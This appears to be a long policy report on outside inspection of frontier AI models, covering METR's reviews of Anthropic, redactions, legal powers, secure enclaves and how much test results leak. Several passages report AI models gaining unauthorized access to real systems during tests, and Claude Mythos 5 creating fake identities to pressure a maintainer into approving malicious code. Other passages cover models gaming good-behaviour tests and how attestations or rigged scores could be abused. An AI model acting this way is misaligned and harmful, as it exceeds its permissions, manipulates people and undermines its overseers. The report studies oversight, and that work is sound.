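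Fine-tuning has the best record of revealing hidden abilities in open models. On site, an inspector could train the model toward any objective instead of submitting examples to an API that might reject them. Such training comes close to what a thief would do with stolen weights.

These methods produce data that must not leave the building. A full set of gradients has one number per weight, so it is as large as the weights file. Activations can expose the weights too. Much of the network's computation is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 16,384 entries, anyone who records that many independent examples of *x* with the matching *y* can solve for every weight in the table. For one of Llama's square tables, with 268 million weights, the recording would take about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per number, twice the size of the table.

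The inspector's findings are far smaller than the recordings they come from. A probe's scores for 10,000 answers fit in a few dozen kilobytes, so a reviewer can release the scores and hold back the recordings. A limit on file size protects the weights well, but it can't stop the inspector from remembering how the developer trains its models.

Because the best-documented visit to a developer so far relied on internal data and interviews, it tested the rules for people and documents much more than the technical part.

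### What outsiders have found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

Non-public material also let METR check a company's own reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

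Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems that a developer's own checks missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

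In October, METR reviewed another section of an Anthropic risk report, on whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the private version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

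In its longest published investigation at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The data included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and the company's forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

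METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

This was useful because Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public August report but put it below twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

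### The inspected company edits the record

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

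The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. The main published measurement uses an index that combines benchmark scores, and it finds that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. That range runs from almost no change to doing a year's work, at the earlier pace, in about four months. METR preferred a figure near two partly because of evidence that its readers can't see.

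Anthropic's rights over the text, and how it used them, varied between METR's reviews. On the same day as the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which argues that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

| Review | Material METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
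|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Private risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's review of the automated research section, November | Private risk report and other internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described all redactions important to its conclusions |

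Anthropic had the broadest powers over the October review and removed nothing, so a contract's wording is a poor guide to how much a company will remove. That probably depends more on what the evaluator has learned, and an evaluator with deeper access will learn more that the company wants to withhold.

An inspection can be useful even when its evidence stays secret. The IAEA also withholds from the public most of what its inspectors see, but the inspected state doesn't edit the agency's findings, and the agency can share what it learns with its Board of Governors as far as the work requires. No body comparable to the Board read METR's redacted evidence.

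Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's AI research and development. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 because the missing information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason not to publish the information did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private.

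Byrne is right about the principle, but each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak, and a committee would need secure storage and technical staff to use the material. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with a redacted version for the public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but urges the US Congress to subpoena the company.

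Another option is to restrict the redactions. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations ask companies to let evaluators publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Companies could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property could easily cover what Anthropic removed, unless someone other than the company decided what counts as critical.

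### Why access is not evidence

An inspector who can open every file may still be unable to establish much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, and METR's October review is an example. The review's contributors had read a private report, but they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, gives a reason for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). According to Cotra, nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" because companies make few standardized claims that an outsider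 could check. On this view, evidence should be public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Redactions therefore do more harm than they would in a mature field, where readers could at least trust a known procedure.

Evaluators also depend on the company for their evidence. Halfway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this, so there is no sign that the company was hiding a bad result. But if the operator of a nuclear site cancelled an inspector's measurement, the inspector would report that the question remained open and the state might have to answer for it, whereas METR could only disclose what had happened.

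In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some staff of AI companies. Gyges adds that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit in these circumstances.

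This is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but it leaves out what METR published. A captured evaluator would probably not have reported the finding about Anthropic's monitoring or drawn attention to the redactions. But nobody knows how many more criticisms an evaluator with guaranteed access would have made, and METR notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

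### Who can require access

Almost all the access described so far was voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading company to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also cites public statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

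A company that volunteers for inspection can also decline it. In the same month as Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The British government says, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. That may be true of most of them, but the institute can't require companies to submit their models.

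Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information the company has supplied isn't enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

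Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. The IAEA's model agreement similarly limits both what inspectors may ask for and what they may pass on. But Article 92 mentions neither model weights nor visits to a company's premises, so the Commission could do white-box work on site only if the phrase "further appropriate technical means" covers it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release, so the Commission may have trouble getting access to the strongest internal models.

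Other governments are considering similar powers. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

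Such a law would remove a company's power to end an inspection it didn't like. It would solve the redaction problem only if it also gave someone outside the company the right to read the full findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down, whereas METR is a private nonprofit.

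### Government testers with secret questions

Some tests require knowledge that private evaluators can't legally have. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which answers are correct. Much of that information is classified, so the inspector, like the developer, has secrets to protect.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began testing Claude in 2024. Anthropic said that year the work took place in a top-secret computing environment. A tester can't send classified questions to a developer's ordinary server, so the model has to run on a government-approved system. The weights may then have to leave the developer's premises, in which case the developer has to trust the state's security.

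The agency can still share useful information without revealing its questions. It gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. But the public can't check the agency's judgment of what is dangerous, and a foreign government would have little reason to accept a result it could not examine.

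Government staff can also make mistakes with a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on, as was then the institute's standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny reports that the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, and it no longer allows internet access by default. Testing at the developer's site would have prevented this only if the developer had insisted on cutting the connection.

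### What inspectors take away in their heads

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues agree that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. This might happen at METR, for example, which within one year examined internal models at four rival companies and saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress and details of what was holding its research back. Searching inspectors as they leave would not prevent such leaks, because inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

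METR (2026) describes how it tries to prevent such leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the staff working on an unreleased model may see its answers. They refer to the model by a random animal name, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to each other. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff about less obvious slips, such as putting a revealing name on a calendar entry, betting on a prediction market, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a particular model.

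Outsiders may also try to break into the evaluator's systems. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk because the evaluator has less to store on its own systems.

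Job moves between evaluators and developers are harder to control. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a position at Anthropic, and later turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR and others have begun to adopt AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

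Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors. This would make it harder for a company to influence an evaluator with the prospect of a job, and some of what the evaluator knew would be out of date by the time they joined a rival. But many of the people qualified to inspect a leading model have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so a long cooling-off period would leave fewer inspectors.

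Developers also object that supervising visitors takes up their staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would reduce negotiation, and a single liaison for each visit. They argue that companies wouldn't volunteer for outside evaluations so often if the burden outweighed the benefits. This is weak support for deeper access, since most of those evaluations involved much less access.

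Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. But an inspector who has studied a training run might learn enough to help a competitor build a better product, which an accountant rarely does. Assigning separate teams to rival developers would limit what could leak between them, but inspectors could no longer notice that one company had missed a danger another had already found.

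## Running the test inside sealed hardware

An inspector who tests a model through an API or on the developer's server normally has to show the developer the test questions. The questions would stay secret if the developer handed over the weights instead, but in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a frontier model for this purpose.

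A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that the operator cannot read, could protect both the weights and the inspector's questions. The developer loads the weights, the inspector loads the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. Google and several evaluators tried this with a commercial model in 2026. The protection is weaker, though, when the inspected company owns the building where the computer is kept.

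### Why inspectors keep their questions secret

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. Trask and colleagues cite 2024 research that found strong signs of leaked questions in roughly half of 31 models, and 2026 research in which leaks inflated the scores of larger models more. Such leaks can be accidental. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that evaluators have long relied on contracts, and on promises not to record their prompts, to prevent leaks.

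Leaks matter more in an inspection because the developer may deliberately train its model on the questions. If the questions stay secret, the inspector can also use them again on the next model.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides. It notes that a company may want to keep the weights secret even from most of its own staff. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, add that the size of the weights file, or of the code that runs the model, can be highly sensitive too. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services.

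### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The operator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. Enclaves are meant to prevent both.

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses the key to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.

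Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. An operator who examined the memory modules or the disk would find only scrambled data. Recent AI chips extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic, by encrypting the traffic between them and the main processor.

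The inspector still needs to know what software is running. As the machine starts up, each layer of software calculates a cryptographic hash of the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The chip puts these hashes, called measurements, in a signed report called an attestation. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values before sending any questions.

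A dishonest operator might reuse an old report, so the inspector supplies a random number that the new report must contain. The operator might also show a genuine report from one machine and collect the questions on another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys at startup and puts the public one in the report. The inspector uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only the measured software can read.

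A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The software might contain a hidden command that copies the questions to the developer. The remedy is to publish the source code and compile it in a way that gives everyone who repeats the process an identical file. An expert whom the inspector trusts can then read the source, compile it and calculate the hash that the report should contain.

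Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of software closed, so nobody outside the chip companies can check them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator can't alter them to target one inspector. They argue that breaking the protection would take collusion between the operator and the chip's manufacturer. Their argument holds only if the secret numbers stay in the chip, the manufacturer keeps its certification keys secure and the software has no serious flaws.

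### How both sides approve a test

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from the owner of a computer, but a model test has two customers, who must also be protected from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program before sending in a balance.

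A model test follows the same pattern. One side starts the enclave and pays for it, and can therefore switch it off, but has no other privileges. Either side can provide a dummy model or dummy questions so that the other can write compatible code. Both check the attestation, upload their encrypted material and review the code. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code, then releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

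Reviewing the code is harder than in the puzzle because the code may itself be secret. A developer's inference code reveals the model's architecture, and an inspector's grading code may reveal what the inspector is looking for. But even secret code consists largely of basic steps that nobody needs to hide, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, and a program inside the enclave checks that the hidden code uses no others.

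### A prototype on ordinary processors

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three protocols that covers a model from preparation to use by customers.

The preparation protocol is for compressed models, whose hashes differ from those of the originals. The developer sends the encrypted model into an enclave, which compresses it and publishes a signed record of both hashes. Others can then confirm which model the compressed copy came from without seeing either file.

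In the audit protocol, the developer loads the model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and data. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, code and data to one overall score.

The inference protocol lets customers check that the score applies to the model they are using. The developer serves the model from an enclave, which loads it only if its hash matches the published record. Each answer comes with signed evidence that the audited model produced it. This would stop a developer from passing the audit with one model and secretly serving another, but the developer would have to run its whole service inside enclaves.

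Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could use CPUs but not GPUs. They tested the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside the enclave on a CPU with the same number of cores, and the model at 16 bits per weight on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

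| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and 48 times as expensive. The paper's text gives a 21.7-fold cost difference, but that figure matches the run without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores outside an enclave. It cost twice as much as that run mainly because the group had to rent a larger machine.

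The enclave probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy either, since accuracy was also low on the ordinary processor. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the enclave and ordinary processor runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy compared with the GPU run to the compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could handle. An inspector using this prototype would therefore have tested a slightly weaker model than the original.

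At these speeds, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take 19 days in the enclave and about four hours on the GPU, though several enclaves could share the work. The enclave would cost $174 and the GPU less than $4, a difference that hardly matters in an inspection. Memory was a more serious obstacle, because the prototype could hold only a small model and leading models are far larger.

### The first tests with real secrets

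GPUs with enclave support were already available by then. In 2024, staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tested one, an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They rehearsed with public material, using GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's own and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

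The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. They could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had something to protect. AVERI, a research institute whose staff include Brundage, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI took its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent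 crime.

The test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the submissions and approvals.

Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

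The pilot is evidence that a large company's lawyers, security staff and engineers will accept the procedure for a real product. It doesn't show how safe the model is, because Trask and colleagues give no scores and don't say how many prompts the evaluators used. The technical work again seems to have been the easier part, since the group considers legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

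Tests of medical AI also need secrecy on both sides. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that uses enclaves to test medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

### How much AVERI had to take from Google

The pilot didn't meet all the conditions of its design. Google would have had to rebuild Gemini's software from open-source parts so that a program could check the hidden sections against the list of safe operations. The team decided this was too much engineering for the project. As a result, some of the code that handled AVERI's prompts in readable form ran without AVERI being able to inspect it or have it checked. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

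The evidence about the operating system also had a gap. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because the process uses Google's private signing keys.

The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Google thus developed the model, owned the computer and provided the assurance that the computer was running the right software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

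How serious this is depends on what the evaluator fears. If AVERI was mainly worried that its prompts might accidentally enter Google's training data, the pilot was a real improvement on a contract, because a leak would now take deliberate effort or an unusual mistake. An inspector who suspected Google of cheating would have gained much less, but could ask for another company's cloud and an independent service to check the attestation. The team behind the 2024 trial noted that anyone could run such a service, though both sides would have to trust its operator.

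An enclave also hides the test from people who might notice something going wrong. When an inspector uses an API, the developer can see whether someone is misusing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. In the pilot, Google couldn't read the prompts or the answers, while AVERI received the answers in full. For more dangerous models, the two sides might want the approved code to block or flag certain requests, or to release less than the full answers.

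Encryption also does not keep a model contained. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This would require additional checks during the test, because the measurements they describe are taken as each layer of software loads and would not reflect later changes in memory.

### What the protection costs

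On current hardware, an enclave slows a model down very little. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs:

| Task | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts, well configured | About 1% to 3% |
| Answering prompts, badly configured | 30% to 40% |
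| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Their company, Confidential.ai, sells this technology, which the industry calls confidential computing. They measured only performance and assumed the technology was secure. Their measurements exclude the time needed to start the enclave and check its attestation.

The GPUs do their arithmetic at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication between chips. Sending one command from the main processor to a GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Producing a single token can take hundreds of commands, but software can record the whole sequence once and replay it with one command. In a synthetic test, the enclave made each step take 2.41 times as long when commands were sent individually and 1.04 times as long when they were replayed. Training is slower because GPUs working on the same model constantly exchange data,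 which they have to encrypt.

A 13% slowdown would lengthen an inspector's ten-hour fine-tuning run to a little over eleven hours.

Enclaves slow the work more when inspectors study a model's internals. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that lets an inspector record and change a model's activations inside an enclave, while separate controls limit what leaves the enclave. Pour Demain tried the system on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report that the protection slowed the work by 33% to 38%.

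The recording tool caused most of this slowdown, because it has to copy out the activations at each layer and so can't use the replay trick. In one comparison, a task took 0.445 seconds without the tool or an enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool alone more than tripled the time, a delay an inspector would also face in an ordinary server room. Work with the tool that takes a week there would take less than ten days in an enclave.

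This arrangement could also make inspections on a developer's premises safer, because the approved code could release a probe's scores and delete the recorded activations before anyone saw them. The output controls would then have to stop anyone from hiding other data in the scores.

Memory is no longer the obstacle it was for Schnabl and colleagues. Eight B200 GPUs together have more than 1,400 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the largest Llama 3.1 model at two bytes per weight. The biggest models may still need several servers. Trask and colleagues list running across several servers as their next step, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between servers. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages in a large cluster could reveal something about the model.

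### When the inspected company owns the building

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine and equipment costing under $1,000 can forge attestations. The weakness affects nearly all the server enclaves then on sale, including those from Intel and AMD, and the researchers expect it to last for the foreseeable future.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, so their customers have to trust whoever runs the data center. Security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

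The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a computer from a large cloud company. The company has little to gain from a patient's records and would lose many customers if someone caught its staff tampering with machines. But a developer that hosts its own inspection has access to the machines and a motive to tamper with them. It also has far more than $1,000 to spend and may have months to prepare.

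With a forged attestation, the developer could persuade the inspector to send the questions to an unprotected machine. It could also run the test on a better-behaved model and present the result as genuine. If the inspector owned the building instead, the weights would be at risk:

| Who controls the building | What a forged attestation would put at risk |
|---|---|
| Developer | The test questions and the honesty of the result |
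| Inspector | The weights, and the honesty of the result if the inspector wants to accuse the developer falsely |
| Neutral organization | All of these, if its staff cheat or an intruder gets in |
| Developer and inspector together | All of these, but only if someone gets past both sides' guards |

Losing the questions does less damage than losing the weights, because an inspector can write new questions. This is a good reason to leave the machine with the developer despite the risk. A false result is harder to deal with, because the inspector might never discover it. As a partial check, the inspector could also send a few spare questions to the public version of the model and see whether the answers differ noticeably. That would catch a crude substitution but not a careful one, and it wouldn't work for a model that the public can't use.

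If the test moved to a neutral site, the people with access to the hardware would no longer be the ones with a motive to attack it. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a program in July 2026 that tests volunteers' models on secret data in a closed environment, though its first tasks only involve analyzing images. A developer would risk much more by sending a leading model to such a site. With an enclave, the site's staff would at least have to break into the hardware to copy the weights, whereas on an ordinary server they could read the file. But a site that held weights from several developers would be an attractive target for spies.

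The two sides could instead guard a machine together on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras to protect equipment they leave behind, and a server is small enough to lock in a cage. Each side would put its own seal on the cage and watch it with its own camera. They would have to start guarding the server before it arrived, because someone could tamper with it on the way. Even so, protecting one server for a few weeks is far easier than protecting every computer in a data center, so joint guarding is more practical for a test than for checking which model a company serves to its customers every day.

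Chuang and colleagues suggest two measures that would help with either arrangement. Users can ask for evidence that the machine is in a secure data center, or they can accept attestations only from individual processors they know are in a safe place. Some operators of blockchain services, which also rely on enclaves, are already introducing both. An inspector could apply the second measure by recording the processor's identity before the cage was locked.

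Another option is to repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves. To fake the result, the attacker must break all three, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. To steal the weights or the questions, the attacker needs to break only one, and the chance of that is about 14%. The 2025 findings applied to both Intel and AMD, so the chances are not actually independent, and the gain in trust would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

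If the developer hosts all the machines, only the inspector's questions are at greater risk, because the weights never leave the developer's control. This arrangement therefore suits an inspector who can spare some questions and worries more about a false result than about losing them.

A treaty between rival governments would make the choice of manufacturer harder. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American, and a Chinese inspector might suspect that the US government could make one of them certify a false key. Running the test on both American and Chinese chips would give each government a report signed by hardware it trusted. But each country's developers would have to load their weights into a chip designed in the other country. They could limit the danger by keeping the machine off outside networks, releasing only the agreed result and destroying the chip afterwards, as some physicists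 have proposed for devices that measure warheads.

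## Proofs and automated inspectors that release only a verdict

Even an unbreakable enclave has to release a result that depends on the secret weights. Before agreeing to an inspection, a developer will therefore want to know how much the result can reveal about them. A single score reveals very little, but the leaks from many scores add up, and some valuable secrets take little information to reveal.

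Other designs also release only an agreed answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test itself and proves mathematically that it has reported the result correctly. In an automated inspection, both sides agree on an AI model, which examines the secret material and reports in a fixed format. The operators then erase the model's memory.

### How many bits a result can carry

A test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, from 0 to 500, so a score carries at most log₂(501), or about 9 bits. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits. If an inspector rigged the test to send out pieces of the weights disguised as scores, sending them all would take about 890 billion tests. More detailed results carry more:

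| What the inspector receives | Most it can carry | Inspections needed to carry out all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 8 trillion |
| A score out of 500 | 9 bits | 890 billion |
| Right or wrong for each of 500 questions | 500 bits | 16 billion |
| The full text of 500 answers, 300 tokens each | About 2.5 million bits | 3 million |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3.1, which gives at most 17 bits per token. All these figures are upper limits that hold for any test a dishonest inspector could write. An honest inspector's test leaks less, because much of the result is predictable.

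Results from repeated tests add up. A hundred scores can carry 900 bits, enough for about 110 letters of text. An inspector who chooses each test after seeing the last result can also learn the same fact in fewer tests. Suppose a model has between 1 and 128 layers, and each test reveals only whether the number is greater than a chosen value. The inspector would need 127 tests to be sure of the number if the values were fixed in advance, but only seven if they chose each value to halve the remaining range.

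Even a few bits can reveal valuable information. One bit can reveal whether a rival has abandoned an expensive training method. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, so 29 rigged scores could carry the key to an encrypted weights file that a spy had already copied.

The count has to include everything the inspector can observe. If a test can take up to 1,000 seconds and the inspector times it to the nearest second, the duration can carry about 10 bits, more than the score itself. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran AI models in an enclave and padded every answer to the same length so that the timing revealed nothing about the content.

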